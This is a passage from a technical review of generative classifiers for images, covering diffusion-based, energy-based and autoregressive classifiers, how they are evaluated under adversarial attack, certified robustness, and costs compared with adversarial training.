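|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.43% | 64.34% | 38.89 |
| Without the density of clean images | 90.61% | 64.71% | 146.02 |
| Without the density of attacked images | 74.16% | 43.56% | 69.37 |

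Without the density of attacked images, training collapsed after 20 epochs, which probably explains much of the low accuracy in that row. Without the density of clean images, p(x), the model generated far worse pictures but was just as robust. EB-JDAT's robustness therefore seems to come from training on attacked images and keeping their energy close to that of clean ones, while learning p(x) mainly improves the pictures.

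## Predicting with diffusion models

EB-JDAT's images are fairly crude, as its high FID shows. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) builds a classifier from a diffusion model with an FID of about 3, which suggests that the model describes each class much better. But a diffusion model doesn't give an exact density, so the classifier has to use a bound on it.

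### From prediction errors to class probabilities

To score a class y, the classifier adds known noise ε to the input x, tells the network that the image belongs to class y, and asks it to guess the noise. A network told that a noisy cat is a cat should guess slightly better than one told it is a dog. The squared error, averaged over noise levels and random draws, gives a lower bound on the log density:

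log p(x|y) ≥ −E[ wₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖² ] + C,

where ε̂ is the guess, wₜ is the weight of noise level t, and C is a small constant that Chen and colleagues ignore. They put the bound in place of log p(x|y) in Bayes' rule. If the classes are equally common, this gives

p(y|x) = exp(−e_y) / Σ exp(−e_c),

where e_y is the weighted error for class y and the sum runs over all classes. If they aren't, one adds log p(y) to each class's score.

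The derivation assumes that the gap between the bound and the true log density is zero for every class, but it would also work if the gap were the same for every class, because equal gaps cancel when the classes are compared.

Here are some invented errors for one image at three noise levels, with the weights already applied:

| Noise level | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
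| Medium | 14.0 | 14.9 | 17.2 |
| High | 7.1 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| Total | 41.2 | 42.6 | 47.2 |

The dog's total is 1.4 higher than the cat's, and the truck's is 6.0 higher than the cat's. The exponentials of the negative totals for cat, dog and truck are in the ratio 1 : 0.247 : 0.0025, which normalises to posterior probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.002. Most of each total is the same for all the classes and cancels in the normalisation.

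The decision depends on a difference of about 3% between large random numbers. An unlucky draw of noise that added 2 to only the cat's total would change the prediction to dog. If all classes are scored on the same noisy images, an unlucky draw affects them all in much the same way.

The scale of the errors also affects the probabilities. If the errors at the three levels are averaged instead of added, the cat remains the most probable class, but its probability falls to 0.57. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) point out in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* that, in practice, diffusion classifiers are more accurate with every wₜ set to 1 than with the weights that make the bound valid. With equal weights, the softmax still ranks the classes well, but its output is only loosely a Bayesian posterior.

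### The cost of a prediction

With K classes and T noise levels, one prediction takes K × T network evaluations, or 10,000 for ten classes and 1,000 levels. On a single consumer GPU, Chen and colleagues needed 9.76 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network.

Using fewer noise levels saves time and hardly changes a diffusion classifier's accuracy on clean images, but Chen and colleagues found that it considerably reduced robust accuracy. Anyone who speeds up a classifier this way should therefore test it again under attack.

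Their own solution, a multi-head network, removes the factor K and needs only T evaluations per image. An ordinary diffusion network takes the class as an input and returns one prediction of the noise, so every class needs a separate run. They changed the last layer to return a prediction for every class at once, which for CIFAR-10 means 30 output channels instead of 3.

The network was hard to train. With the usual diffusion loss, it generated images as good as an ordinary diffusion network's but classified only 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly, because its guesses for different classes were almost identical. Training it directly as a classifier raised test accuracy to 82.48%, but its robust accuracy was 0% and the images it generated looked like noise. The final version was trained to reproduce an ordinary diffusion network's guesses for all classes.

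The failed attempt used the same architecture and decision rule as the robust version, so comparing noise-prediction errors is evidently not enough for robustness. Chen and colleagues suspect that a network has to learn robust features to denoise, but doesn't need them when it is trained only to classify.

When there are many classes, the usual shortcut is to eliminate most of them after a few evaluations each. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes a two-stage procedure that scores every class with 25 noisy images, then rescores the best five with 250 each. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this takes 26,250 evaluations instead of 250,000, which is still a lot of computation for one photograph.

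A good image generator can also be a poor classifier. Many recent generators use flow matching, which trains a network to predict the direction from noise to image instead of the noise. *BiGain* (2026) converted the predictions of one such model, FLUX.1-dev, into estimates of the noise and found that the model classified images barely better than chance. On 100 ImageNet classes, with 25 noisy images per class, a classifier based on the related MeanFlow model was 50.30% accurate, compared with 86.32% for one based on a standard diffusion model.

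### What a perfect diffusion model would do

Without any added defence, the diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues was 93.55% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 35.94% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255. The accuracy under attack is far higher than JEM's but far lower than that of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues then worked out what a diffusion model with the lowest possible loss would do, to find out whether the shortfall came from the approach or from the particular model.

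Suppose the model has to fit a finite set of labelled images. If the stored image xᵢ was the source of a noisy image xₜ, the noise must have been (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · xᵢ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ). The best guess for class y averages this over all stored images of the class, weighted by how probable each one is as the source. Substituting the formula for xₜ makes the actual noise cancel, which leaves the error

‖ε̂ − ε‖² = ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ) · ‖x − m_y‖²,

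where m_y is the weighted average of the stored images. At low noise levels, which count most, m_y is practically the stored image nearest to the input. The perfect model therefore behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, and picks the class with the closest stored image.

This classifier kept 100% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that accurate density estimation makes classification robust, and that the trained model was less robust because its density was inaccurate or its bound was loose.

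But they define the perfect model as the one with the lowest loss on the training and test sets together, so it stores each test image under its correct label. An attack at 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), so the original stays within 1.74 of the attacked version. To change the prediction, an image of another class would have to lie within roughly 3.5 of the original. The 100% mainly shows that images of different classes are rarely or never this close in CIFAR-10.

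The theorem has little bearing on new photographs. A model that fits only its training images perfectly would classify a new photograph by its pixel distance to those images, which is a poor measure of what a picture shows. It could also only generate copies of them. A useful diffusion model has to depart from this optimum to generalise, so the theorem is no reason to expect robust accuracy to approach 100% as diffusion models improve.

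### Moving the input before classifying it

To improve on 35.94%, Chen and colleagues first adjust the input image so that the model describes it better, which they call likelihood maximisation. This lowers the model's noise-prediction error, computed without a class label because the true label is unknown. The adjustment uses five small gradient updates, each with one random noise level and one random draw of noise, and keeps the image within 8/255 of the original input. The diffusion classifier then labels the adjusted image. They call the combination the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

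The limit of 8/255 is a compromise, because a small limit keeps the image close to the attacker's version, while a large one can turn it into an image of another class. In experiments on 100 images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the limit grew.

The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using 512 test images.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Seconds per image |
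|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 9.76 |
| Likelihood step, then a discriminative network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 0.10 |
| Likelihood step, then the diffusion classifier | 88.18% | 80.07% | 9.86 |
| Likelihood step, then the multi-head diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 1.43 |

The main result is the 75.67% in the last row. Switching to the multi-head network lowered robustness by 4.4 points, although the paper describes it as intact.

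The second row is more useful for deciding where to use a density. The likelihood step is a form of purification, and it reached 71.68% when followed by a discriminative network. Replacing that network with a diffusion classifier added 4 points in the fast version and 8 in the slow one. Most of the robustness therefore comes from using the density to change the input, and a smaller part from using it to classify the input. The diffusion classifier added more after a weaker purification step. DiffPure, a standard purification method, reached 69.92% with a diffusion classifier and 53.52% with a discriminative network.

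When each gradient step averaged over all noise levels instead of using a random one, robust accuracy with the discriminative network fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. Chen and colleagues think the random levels smooth away the small irregularities that adversarial examples exploit. Accuracy would also have fallen if the randomness had only been hindering the attack, but they reject this explanation because they averaged gradients over 100 draws. With the diffusion classifier, the same change lowered robust accuracy only from 80.07% to 73.24%, so its robustness depends much less on the random levels.

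On CIFAR-100, the Robust Diffusion Classifier had 53.12% robust accuracy on 128 test images, compared with 39.06% without the likelihood step. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it scored 58.40% at 4/255, while the best adversarially trained network scored 56.64%. That test used 256 images, so the lead is four or five images.

### How far to trust the 75.67%

The classifier is not eligible for RobustBench because it is random and runs an optimisation loop at prediction time. Attacking it properly also takes a great deal of memory. The likelihood step already uses gradients of the diffusion model, so an attacker who wants the exact gradient of the whole system needs second derivatives.

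Chen and colleagues therefore used an approximation called BPDA. The attack runs the likelihood step normally but computes gradients as if the step returned its input unchanged. They could compare this with exact gradients only for a version with one likelihood step instead of five. Accuracy under attack was nearly the same, at 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with the approximation.

This supports the approximation for one step. With five steps, accuracy under the approximate attack is 75.67%, so the other four steps add nearly 6 points that nobody could check with exact gradients. The approximation leaves out each step's effect on the image, so it leaves out more as the number of steps grows.

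They tried several other attacks:

- One attack also kept the model's noise-prediction error low, so that the likelihood step would have less reason to change the image. It left 77.54% accuracy, so it was slightly weaker than the standard attack.
- Another made the classifier's scores match those of a real image from another class, an idea Tramèr and colleagues had recommended. It left 90.04% accuracy, slightly above the 89.85% on clean images. An attack with no effect at all is more likely to have failed as an optimisation than to have revealed robustness. Adding the usual classification loss reduced accuracy only to 86.72%.
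- Averaging gradients over 1, 5 or 10 random draws made no difference. All three versions left 68.75% accuracy on 64 images.

They also looked for signs of gradient masking. Gradients computed repeatedly for the same image pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and were about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. The attacks also reduced the multi-head network trained directly as a classifier to 0% robust accuracy, so they can defeat a classifier of this form. These checks make gross masking unlikely. However, Deep Bayes also passed its developers' gradient check, and an attack aimed at the right term of its score later defeated it.

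*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences, and one that found PGD with averaged gradients more effective. These findings come from research on purification, but the likelihood step is a kind of purification and accounts for most of the gain, so the 75.67% is best read as an upper bound. It was 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network of the time on the same 512 images, but the sampling error alone is about 1.9 points.

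*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports a higher accuracy, 82.81% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image diffusion model, on attacked images with their correct labels. The figure deserves less trust because all the attacked test images were made to fool a ResNet-50, an ordinary network, rather than the diffusion classifier. They test whether attacks on one network transfer to a very different one, but a real attacker would target the diffusion classifier itself.

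Before fine-tuning, the diffusion classifier was 79.52% accurate on the AutoAttack images but only 42.30% accurate on images from plain PGD. This also looks odd for a test of robustness, because AutoAttack is the stronger attack on the network it targets. But when attacked images are only transferred, their strength against the original target is a poor guide to how much they lower another classifier's accuracy.

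### Guarantees from random noise

A mathematical guarantee would cover every attack that makes only small changes to the input, including attacks not yet invented. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, a second paper by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), shows that the plain diffusion classifier already has one. The classifier's scores are averages over Gaussian noise. Adding this noise to two nearby inputs produces largely overlapping distributions of noisy images, so the averages can't differ much, however irregular the network is. The paper derives the fastest rate at which a class probability can change. Dividing the leading class's margin by that rate, with a suitable constant, gives a certified radius.

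The radius averages only 0.156 in Euclidean distance, and the formula cannot give more than 0.39. The formula assumes, far too pessimistically, that the probabilities change at the fastest possible rate all the way from the original image to the attacked one.

Randomised smoothing gives larger radii. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B, no change shorter than

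R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The classifier that casts the votes must work well on noisy images, and a standard diffusion classifier expects clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore derived a bound on the log density of an image that already contains noise. They built two classifiers from it:

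- The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) adds more noise to the image and then considers a step back to a slightly lower noise level. It compares the step computed exactly from the original noisy image with the step the network predicts for each class, and sums the squared differences over all higher noise levels.
- The Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (APNDC) first denoises the image once, without a class. It then adds more noise, denoises the result under each class and measures how far each outcome is from the first one. This has the effect of averaging EPNDC over many noisy versions of the image, and costs only one extra network evaluation.

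The table gives certified accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 test images, which is the percentage of images that a method classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation within the stated ℓ2 radius changes the prediction. DensePure, an earlier method, denoises the image with a diffusion model and then passes it to a discriminative classifier trained with extra data.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
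|---|---|---|---|
| Original randomised smoothing | 61.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then a standard diffusion classifier | 68.8 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, 100 noise levels | 77.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 80.7 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

At a radius of 0.5, APNDC with 1,000 levels certified 70.7% of images, about 6 points more than DensePure. At 1.0 it has no advantage over MACER, which trains a network specifically for large radii and certified 38.0%. No single classifier achieves all the results in a row of the table, because larger radii need noisier copies of each image. The version of APNDC with the best result at 1.0 classifies only 77.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.2% for the version used at smaller radii.

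These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the usual ℓ∞ attack allows. A change of up to 8/255 in every pixel can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, well above every radius in the table. A certified radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against changes of up to about 2.3/255 in every pixel.

Certifying one image takes 10 million or 100 million network evaluations, because each of 10,000 noisy copies is scored for ten classes at 100 or 1,000 noise levels. (The published totals are ten times as high, which doesn't match the paper's own formula.) At 1,000 evaluations a second, 100 million would take about 28 hours. Earlier methods used 100,000 copies, which gives them an advantage at large radii. Even if all 10,000 copies are classified the same way, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on the true share of copies given that class is 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000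 copies the limit is 0.95.

Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring all the classes on the same noisy images. The plain diffusion classifier then needed only eight noise levels to keep its clean accuracy. Their first paper had found no benefit from sharing noise because its classifier used every noise level, which already averaged out the errors.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, a quick first pass also ruled out most classes. APNDC certified 46.3% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0, compared with 35.4% and 18.6% for DensePure without extra data. APNDC used 1,000 copies per image, a tenth of the usual number.

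### Faster prediction with autoregressive models

An autoregressive model computes log p(x|y) in a single pass per class, so it avoids the factor T. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* applies this to visual autoregressive (VAR) models, which convert an image into discrete codes (tokens) at several resolutions. The model predicts the tokens at each resolution from those at coarser resolutions, and the density is the product of all the token probabilities.

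Such a model, used directly, classified 83.30% of images from 100 ImageNet classes correctly. One weakness was the conversion into tokens. Adding a little noise to the image's internal representation changed 69% of the tokens, and with them the density, although the reconstructed image looked the same. Summing the densities of several slightly noisy versions raised accuracy to 88.26%.

The second improvement addresses a problem that Fetaya and colleagues identified, which is that maximum likelihood gives a model little reason to use the label. Fine-tuning raised the density of each training image under its correct label and lowered it under a wrong one, relative to the original model. This alone raised accuracy to 88.68%, but it makes the training partly discriminative. Fine-tuning also slightly lowered accuracy on sketches, which suggests that the model came to rely more on details specific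 to its training images.

The complete method, A-VARC+, also eliminates classes in stages. The coarsest resolutions have few tokens (the first five have 55 of the 680) but are enough to tell a fish from a hen. A-VARC+ uses the first six resolutions to choose ten candidate classes, the full density to reduce them to three, and the smoothed density to pick one.

| Classifier, 100 ImageNet classes | Accuracy | Billions of operations per image |
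|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier, two stages | 90.30% | 415,056 |
| A-VARC+ | 89.32% | 4,649 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.90% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.20% | 16.9 |

A-VARC+ needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier and is about one point less accurate. It still needs 275 times as much computation as the vision transformer in the last row, which is more accurate.

The main robustness tests of A-VARC+ are on distribution shift, where it has little advantage. On sketches of the same objects, it was 34.0% accurate, compared with 53.7% for the diffusion classifier. The researchers suggest that the diffusion classifier's robustness on sketches comes from being trained to denoise rather than from being generative.

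Sudakov and colleagues found a different explanation for the weakness of autoregressive classifiers. Most of these models predict tokens in one fixed order, which tends to make them rely on a few parts of the object. Sudakov and colleagues used RandAR, which can predict tokens in any order, and averaged its log density over 20 random orders, the same ones for every class. With the larger of their two main models, accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes rose from 71.2% with one order to 81.3% with 20.

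Averaging the densities themselves, the direct application of probability theory, reached only 76.0%. Log densities can differ between orders by many units, so the order with the highest density dominates a plain average, while every order has a noticeable effect on an average of logs. Sudakov and colleagues suspect another reason, that RandAR was trained on the average of the logs.

At the same model size, a diffusion classifier reached 77.2% and A-VARC+ 71.9%. RandAR was up to 25 times faster than the diffusion classifier and came close to the 82.7% reached by DINOv2, a leading discriminative model that learns its features without labels. On sketches, RandAR was the best of the four at 45.9%, against 36.7% for the diffusion classifier. This is evidence against the idea that a model must be trained to denoise to be robust to such shifts.

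Neither set of results shows how well these classifiers would withstand an attack. Converting an image into discrete tokens gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so standard attacks would fail on such a classifier even if it were fragile. A convincing test would have to approximate the gradient or attack the tokens directly. Since slight noise can change most of the tokens, an attacker who chooses the noise may have a lot of control over the density.

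Even the fastest of these classifiers requires some computation for every class. Sudakov and colleagues propose distilling them into discriminative networks, which would run as fast as ordinary classifiers and use the density only during training.

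## Training on a density compared with predicting from it

A network distilled from a generative classifier would run quickly, but it would be worth having only if the generative classifier were robust and the network kept that robustness. Neither is guaranteed, and both matter to an engineer who has a good density p(x|y) and must decide whether to draw training points from it or classify with it using Bayes' rule.

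If the density and the priors are exact, Bayes' rule gives the most probable class for every input, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs. Accuracy under attack also depends on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary, which Bayes' rule does not factor in.

### Exact densities that give fragile predictions

Suppose two equally common classes on a line are both Gaussian with mean 0, and class A has a standard deviation of 0.01 while class B has a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule assigns an input to A if it lies within about 0.03 of zero, and is 98.7% accurate. But every member of A that it classifies correctly is within about 0.03 of a boundary. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can make the rule misclassify all of A and about a tenth of B, which leaves 45% robust accuracy.

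Moving the boundary out to 0.13 lowers clean accuracy to 95% but raises robust accuracy to 91%. Adversarial training on samples from the two densities would move the boundary in this direction, because its loss depends on the worst input within the attacker's reach. Even though the density is exact here, it is more useful as a source of training data than as a classifier.

Richardson and Weiss (2021) worked out in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* when the optimal classifier is robust and when it is fragile. In the simplest robust case, both classes are Gaussian with the same small spread in every direction. For almost all inputs, altering the prediction then requires a change at least half as long as the distance between the two means, regardless of the number of features.

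Their second theorem covers mixtures of factor analysers, which describe each class as a collection of flat sheets, each blurred by a little noise. Suppose the noise is equally small on every sheet and all the sheets extend equally far along their own directions. The log density of a sheet is then roughly −(distance to the sheet)² / 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, plus a term that is the same for all sheets and cancels. As σ shrinks, the optimal rule picks the class with the nearest sheet. As in analysis by synthesis, its prediction stays the same under any change shorter than half the smallest gap between sheets of different classes. The proof also assumes that the sheets within a class are well separated.

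The third theorem generalises the example on the line. If one class has almost no variance in some direction and the other has some variance in every direction, almost every member of the first class lies arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. Discrete features can cause a similar failure. If a corner pixel is black in every image of a 1, but the density for 7 allows any value there, lightening that pixel by one step gives the image zero probability under the density for 1, and the rule classifies it as a 7. These failures occur with the true density, whereas Fetaya and colleagues needed a slightly wrong one to construct their counterexample.

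### Fifteen datasets with a known optimal classifier

Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss made image datasets with known densities. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class in 15 two-class problems. Twelve problems used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with classes such as smiling and not smiling. The other three were pairs of MNIST digits. They sampled new training and test images from the fitted models. Because the images came from these models, Bayes' rule with the fitted densities is the optimal classifier for them, and its accuracy was close to 100%.

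Each dataset had a symmetric and an asymmetric version. In the symmetric version, every component had the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one diffuse component with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred near the average image.

The researchers attacked each classifier with no limit on the size of the change and measured the average Euclidean length of the change that flipped the prediction. On faces, changes shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 were easy to see. On the male/female dataset, fooling the optimal rule took an average change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For smiling, the figures were 3.1 and 0.8. One diffuse component per class was therefore enough to make an optimal classifier vulnerable to small changes.

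The symmetric result also fits the second theorem. An average male/female image was 6.2 away from the nearest sheet of the other class, so the theorem predicts a flip at about 3.1.

### Networks trained on the samples

Richardson and Weiss then trained ordinary classifiers on the symmetric samples, for which they knew an accurate and robust classifier existed. They used a small convolutional network and support vector machines (SVMs), which fit the boundary with the widest margin. A linear SVM's boundary is always flat. An RBF SVM adds up Gaussian bumps centred on training examples, with positive weights for one class and negative for the other, so its score resembles the difference between two kernel density estimates.

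The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Optimal rule | Network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network classified nearly all the unaltered images correctly, but on faces it took only about a quarter as much change to fool it as to fool the optimal rule. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did generating more training data, up to a million images. The researchers conclude that all 15 networks were fragile, but the evidence is much stronger for faces than for digits. On the digits 4 and 5, fooling the network took 70% of the change needed to fool the optimal rule, and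 the researchers count the RBF SVM as robust on smiling, where it reached 71%.

More samples probably failed to help because they lie too close to their sheets. Symmetric samples have a standard deviation of only about 0.01 in any one direction off their sheet, so a change of 0.86 straight off the sheet is 86 standard deviations. Practically no training image lands there, and the network has to extrapolate. Bayes' rule doesn't require this extrapolation, because the formula for the density applies everywhere. GenLabel's relabelled mixtures cover some of the space between classes, but only along lines between training points.

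Adversarial training supplies labelled points in the missing directions. Richardson and Weiss trained the network with TRADES on the same samples, and one setting made it robust but considerably less accurate than the optimal rule or the RBF SVM. The gain in robustness is consistent with the results on generated images for CIFAR-10, where such gains came from attacking those images during training. Ordinary training on samples cannot be relied on to make a network as robust as a classifier that predicts from the density.

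### How far the result extends

Theory supports the finding for at least one kind of network. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) study data made of Gaussian clusters that have the same spread and whose centres point in nearly perpendicular directions. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, classifies new data well but can be fooled by a change much smaller than the distance between clusters. The same change works on different inputs. They also prove that a robust network of the same kind exists, which can only be fooled by a change comparable to the distance between clusters.

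This happens because, once the training loss is low, gradient flow moves towards solutions with small weights that still classify every example by a fixed margin. Small weights don't guarantee a large distance between the examples and the decision boundary. The theorem holds for networks of any width and for large training sets, so neither more parameters nor more samples would remove the problem. Changing the activation function might, as *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) reports that modifying the ReLU can make the same training method tend towards robust networks.

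The experiments are limited because the images are blurry, the networks are small by current standards, and the researchers imposed the symmetry instead of finding it in real data. The comparison also isn't quite even, since they attacked the network with the Carlini–Wagner method but mostly used simple gradient steps against the optimal rule and the SVMs. They repeated some of those tests with Carlini–Wagner and got similar distances.

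The averages include only successful attacks, and the attack on the RBF SVM failed for 10% of the smiling images and up to 26% of those in other face datasets. The RBF SVM was less accurate than the network, at 96% for smiling and 86% for brown hair. Richardson and Weiss don't recommend going back to SVMs.

The ranking was the same on real images, for five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The optimal rule for real images is unknown, so these tests cannot show that the networks fell short of it. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the network.

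Other evidence suggests that real classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255. A classifier that had access to every possible member of each class, and picked the class with the nearest member, would withstand any change up to half the smallest distance between classes.

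Nobody has such a list, and 60,000 images give little information about the rarer images between classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack at 8/255 sometimes makes an image unrecognisable to people, so no classifier could be expected to give such an image its original label. The measured gaps show that a robust classifier is possible on CIFAR-10's own images, but not that a learned density would provide one.

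### Three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison on photographs, testing adversarially trained networks and diffusion classifiers on the same 512 CIFAR-10 images. Besides the usual ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, they used a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Both adversarially trained networks used images from a modern diffusion model. The last row is the Robust Diffusion Classifier, which adjusts the input to make it more probable before classifying it.

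| System | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

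Adversarial training works best against the attack it was designed for. The network trained against ℓ2 attacks resisted them better than the Robust Diffusion Classifier did (84.77% compared with 82.03%), but it lost more than 30 points when the attack changed to ℓ∞. Neither adversarially trained network had useful resistance to the spatial attack. The diffusion classifiers were not trained against any attack, so they did not specialise in one.

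For robustness, how a classifier calculates a density seems to matter as much as having one. The score-based generative classifier uses a close relative of a diffusion model, but calculates log p(x|y) by integration instead of from noise-prediction errors. It was more accurate than the diffusion classifier on clean images, yet every attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

The spatial results for the diffusion classifiers look too good. The plain diffusion classifier's accuracy under attack, 93.55%, is the same as its clean accuracy, so the attack failed on all 479 images that the classifier had got right. With likelihood maximisation, the two accuracies differ by two images. The same attack defeated JEM and the score-based classifier, so it can fool generative classifiers, and the diffusion classifier may be more robust to it. But because the attack never succeeded against the plain diffusion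 classifier, the result doesn't show how much stronger the attack would have to be to fool it.

Chen and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps at a single limit. A useful check would be to raise the limit until the images become unrecognisable, because accuracy has to collapse at some point if the attack works. Another would be to test the diffusion classifier on the images that fooled the adversarially trained network.

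The spatial attack also accounts for most of the gap in the paper's main comparison. Averaged over all three attacks, the Robust Diffusion Classifier scored 82.38% and the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scored 47.85%, a lead of 34.5 points. Over the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks alone, the averages are 78.85% and 70.32%, a lead of 8.5 points.

### Sampling error on 512 images

With n test images and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70.90% on 512 images this is 2.0 points, and for 75.67% it is 1.9. If the two results came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference would be

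√(2.0² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.8 points.

The 4.77-point lead on the ℓ∞ attack, about 24 images, is then 1.7 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.6 to 10.2 points, which includes zero.

Both systems classified the same images, so a paired comparison would be more precise. Its standard error depends on how many images only one of the two systems got right, which Chen and colleagues don't report. If that was 15% of the images, the standard error is 1.7 points and the lead is clear. If it was 30%, the standard error is 2.4 points and the lead is only just significant. The 12-point lead over the same network under the ℓ2 attack is much too large to be due to chance in which images were sampled.

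Sampling error is also a smaller concern for the ℓ∞ result than the strength of the attack, since a better attack could lower the 75.67% by any amount.

Training can also use the diffusion model in a way that carries over better to other attacks. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang and colleagues aligned a classifier's features with those of a diffusion model. This raised accuracy more under ℓ2 attacks than under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, in all nine comparisons on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the best CIFAR-10 transformer, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 72.00% to 73.68%. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with generated images, it rose from 50.75% to 55.81%, while accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack rose by 0.65 points. This narrows the gap on unfamiliar pixel attacks, but they didn't test spatial attacks.

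### Costs of training and prediction

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation up front, whereas a diffusion classifier requires it for every prediction. The CIFAR-10 transformer above trained for 2,000 epochs, or 100 million image presentations. Each adversarial update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, so this training took as much as about 18,000 ordinary passes through CIFAR-10. It also required generating 50 million images first. A diffusion classifier can use an existing class-conditional model without further training, although the faster multi-head version needs 100 epochs of distillation.

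The times per image that Chen and colleagues measured on one consumer GPU translate into very different totals for a million images:

| System | Seconds per image | Time for a million images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 0.01 | 2.8 hours |
| Multi-head diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 1.43 | 17 days |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 9.76 | 113 days |

If adversarial training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, it uses less total compute than the plain diffusion classifier after about 370,000 predictions, and less than the multi-head version after about 2.5 million. Most deployed classifiers make more predictions than that. A diffusion classifier can use less compute for a system that examines a few thousand images a year, or one whose threat model changes so often that an adversarially trained network would need repeated retraining.

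Estimating robustness precisely also takes far more computation for a diffusion classifier than for one trained adversarially. AutoAttack can evaluate an adversarially trained network on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, whereas Chen and colleagues used 512 because attacking a diffusion classifier takes so long.

A compromise that takes less compute is to train a small classifier on the features of a frozen diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports meaningful robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without full adversarial training, though less than that of the best adversarially trained networks. Part of that robustness came from random noise at prediction time. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged its gradients over repeated draws of the noise. With the noise held fixed, a linear classifier on such features still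 resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network, but it wasn't competitive with adversarial training.

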